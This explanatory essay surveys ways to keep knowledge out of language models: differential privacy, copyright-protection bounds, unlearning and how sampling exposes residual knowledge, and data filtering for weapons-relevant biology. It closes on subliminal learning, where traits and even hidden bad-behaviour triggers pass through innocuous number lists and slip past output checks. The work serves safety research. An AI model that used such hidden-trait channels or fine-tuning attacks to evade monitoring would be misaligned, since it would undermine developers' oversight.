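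Deduplication removes some of the exact copies and quotations of a famous novel from the training data. But *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) warns that near-duplicates are hard to detect and can together still have a large effect on a model trained with strong differential privacy.

Reading a heart trace depends on general patterns, which differential privacy is meant to preserve. A hospital would need an ε of around 0.0001 to hide what 10,000 records have in common, and its model would then learn almost nothing else either. The same is true of a dangerous skill that many documents teach. A dangerous method described in a single document would be as well hidden as Jane's diagnosis, so the protection depends on how rare the knowledge is, not on how much harm it could do.

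### A model that never read the book

Copyright raises a narrower question. In the United States, someone who alleges copying must show that the copier had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two people who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a condition called *near access-freeness*. For each copyrighted work C, they compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without access to C. For every prompt x and output y, the condition requires

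log₂ [p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x)] ≤ b,

where b is a number of bits. Any kind of output, including anything substantially similar to C, is then at most 2^b times as likely as it would be from the safe model. If the safe model would produce a passage once in 10^65 attempts, even a b of 100 leaves the chance at about one in 10^35.

Their simplest algorithm splits the data in half, with each work in only one half, and trains a model on each. It then combines the two models' predictions, q₁ and q₂:

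p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of all the minimums, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The limit b is log₂(1/Z(x)). Suppose each model recites a different memorized text half the time and otherwise behaves just like the other. Neither text is ever likely under both models, so the combined model never produces either of them, and b is only 1. The algorithm adds no noise. It removes what the two models don't share.

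This protects novels much better than patients. In the earlier example, a model that memorized Jane's note gives aspirin, insulin and lithium probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and a model without it gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The minimums are 5%, 5% and 20%, which add up to 30%. Dividing each minimum by that total gives lithium a probability of 67%, compared with 23% under PMixED. The leak is limited to 1.7 bits, but that is enough to reveal most of Jane's secret. Even if every token in a 50-token passage leaked as much, the passage would appear only about once in 10^39 attempts. Vyas and colleagues accept this difference because a few bits can seriously breach privacy but are too few to count as copying a work.

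Researchers tested the idea on small image and language models. In the image test, they added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10 and trained one model on everything and two on separate halves. The system drew pictures from the full model and rejected any that were more than 2^500 times as likely under that model as under either half-model. It rejected 3.5% of the pictures, and none of the 2,000 it kept was a copy. The researchers estimate that a model without access to a particular picture would produce it exactly with a probability of around 2^−7,680, so even a 2^500-fold increase would leave an exact copy extremely unlikely. This estimate doesn't cover pictures that are merely very similar.

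For two language models with 350 million weights each, the average limit was 0.23 per token, about 7% of the uncertainty in the next token. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either model alone. The average is less reassuring for memorized passages, where the two models are likely to disagree most.

Withholding a work takes more models when the training data contains several copies of it. If up to m records contain the work, splitting the data into m + 1 parts and training a model on each ensures that at least one model is trained without it. A novel quoted on 1,000 pages could require 1,001 models, unless the developer can find all those pages and put them in the same part.

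### Is that what copyright protects?

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that differential privacy and near access-freeness are both too strict and too lenient for copyright. They are too strict because the law lets people take ideas, facts and methods from a protected work, and sometimes its expression. For example, the rap group 2 Live Crew borrowed heavily from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the US Supreme Court ruled that the parody could be fair use. A model without access to Orbison's song would be unlikely to write the parody, so a strict limit would suppress it.

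The leniency comes from derivative works. Andy Warhol made 16 pictures of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A "safe" model trained on Warhol's pictures without access to the photograph could still reproduce what was original in it, so the model wouldn't be safe.

One possible fix is to train the safe model for a song on the song itself, but let it use the song only in permitted ways. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this can fail because the released model must also stay close to the safe models for every other work. If those models weren't trained on the song, they will give the parody a tiny probability, and the limit will still suppress it.

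In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) replies that nobody proposed replacing copyright law with a formula. The aim is a condition sufficient to prevent copying, so being too lenient defeats the purpose, while being too strict is only wasteful. By that standard, Cohen finds worse problems with near access-freeness than its critics did.

A training method could file every book under a short summary of its ideas, so that the model returns the book when someone types the summary. The model trained on the half of the data with the book then returns it with certainty. The other model has no such entry, but gives every possible text some tiny probability, say 1 in 10^65 for this one. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is therefore zero for every text except the book, and dividing by Z(x) raises the book's probability to 100%, although the prompt contained none of its wording.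 This doesn't violate the theorem, because b for that prompt is about 216 bits, which is large enough to allow the model to return the book with certainty.

A fixed limit for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because near access-freeness doesn't limit the total a user can learn from repeated answers. Cohen proves that however small b is, some models satisfy the definition on every prompt and still let a user rebuild the whole training set from enough answers. These models are deliberately contrived, and Cohen allows that near access-freeness may be useful in practice, but the definition alone can't guarantee much against a user who keeps asking.

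Cohen's alternative is to protect users who wouldn't have copied anyway. Let β be the highest chance that a user would produce something substantially similar to a work if the model had trained without it. If training is differentially private and each work's protected expression appears in at most one record, the user's chance of copying anything is at most

(e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ,

where N is the number of copyrighted works in the data. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, a β of three in a billion keeps the risk below 10%. Cohen suggests that one in a million would be enough for that, but the formula would then put the limit far above 100%.

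Requiring one record per work raises the problem of the famous novel again. Cohen considers building such a dataset feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data used to train a large model from scratch.

### Making a model forget

A developer may also discover after training that a model knows something it shouldn't. *Unlearning* methods try to remove the knowledge without retraining. RMU, a widely used method, disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic by pushing them in a random direction. Others lower the probability of the known answers or spread the probability over many answers.

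Spreading probability across several answers leaves the right one among them, so repeated sampling can reveal it, as it can with memorized text. Yet most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step and can therefore miss answers that sampling would reveal.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled many answers from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested the knowledge was gone. With sampling, the statistical upper limit on the chance of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The true chances may be lower, but the model did produce correct answers.

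To fix this, they made the model less random on questions about the forgotten topic by training it to concentrate its probability on one harmless answer. They kept its answers to other questions varied. In their tests, this nearly eliminated the variation that had allowed the right answer to appear.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested this remedy and others on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The models had to forget 20 of the authors. For each question, the researchers drew 200 answers, and another model judged whether each one implied the true answer. The table shows the chance that at least one answer implies the true one when 1, 8 or 128 are drawn, averaged over the questions. NPO lowers the probability of the original answers, and BLUR-NPO is a later variant.

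| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with Scholten and colleagues' remedy | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods create only an illusion of forgetting, but the last row makes this less clear. The retrained model had never trained on the 20 fictional authors, yet it got 62% of the questions right within 128 attempts. It must have been guessing, perhaps with help from a lenient judge. Only about 12 points of NPO's 74.5% therefore suggest remaining knowledge, and BLUR-NPO gets fewer questions right than the retrained model.

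The same thing happened with news articles. One question was which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus line to a town called Hel. The model retrained without the article gave the right answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model's answers, finds the ones that leak and adds them to the material to unlearn. It works very well by their measure, but the model then gives the true answer far less often than one that had never learned it. Someone who knows the plausible answers could look for the one that never appears. This would also count as a leak under differential privacy, which limits both increases and decreases in an answer's probability. A better target than zero leaks would be the behaviour of a model retrained without that material.

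### Leaving the topic out

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. The filter searched documents for listed terms. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier checked such documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

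The resulting models had 6.9 billion weights and no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, instead of listing them together, the filtered models did no better than chance on the unwanted biology. They still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the topic. Earlier safeguards, added after ordinary training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo one of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text.

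Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers suggest this weakness could be useful, because a company that controls access could give trusted users a database on the topic and withhold it from everyone else.

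They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite biology papers with wrong information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the unwanted biology. The researchers suspect that even false biology helped the models guess at multiple-choice questions.

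In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold cut in computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered model scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, although the largest model was still small by current standards.

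Both projects depended on finding the relevant text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at this scale a critical challenge and proposes steering knowledge of a topic into particular weights during training, so the developer can delete those weights afterwards. It cites a similar method that worked even when the developers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

Differential privacy is worst at withholding a text with many copies and a skill that many documents teach. Filtering the training data can withhold both, but it withholds them from every user. A hospital could leave a novel out of its model's training data, but it couldn't leave out medicine because its staff would need the model to know it.

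### Traits hidden in number lists

A developer that can't remove knowledge from a model might check the model's answers and block any that contain that knowledge. *Subliminal learning* is a reason to doubt that such checks catch everything. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiments in which Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. For example, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The lists never mentioned cats, but a student trained on them sometimes picked up the obsession, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues had also discarded 23% to 38% of the number data because it was in the wrong format.

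This seems to happen partly because small preferences slightly alter many token choices. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes earlier work that traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stopped the transfer. Other researchers found that the teacher's instructions act much like a fixed shift in its activations, and that the student learns a similar shift.

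The effect also occurs in ordinary sentences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used biased teachers to paraphrase text and kept only the faithful paraphrases, so a reader checking the meaning of every sentence would have found nothing to remove. Students became 19.1 percentage points more likely to favour dolphins when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted the teacher's preference.

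Targeted defences have had trouble too. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that traits still transfer through whichever output features a defender leaves unblocked. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing ways of preventing transfer require the defender to know the trait in advance. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may acquire related traits instead of the teacher's own, which makes it harder to know which traits to look for.

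The student normally has to start from the same base model as the teacher, and results are mixed when the two start from different models. The effect is therefore more likely when a company trains new models on the outputs of its old ones than when a rival distills a closed commercial model into its own. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, but researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on it. Most experiments involve simple preferences, such as a favourite animal. Some have transferred hidden triggers for bad behaviour or the ability to imitate a small random network, but that is far from teaching a student medicine through lists of numbers.

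Differential privacy protects individual records, and its guarantee still holds for a student model trained on the teacher's answers, even if those answers are harmless-looking numbers. But a teacher's strong preference for cats isn't an individual record, and noise in the vote counts won't hide it if every model in a voting ensemble has the same preference.
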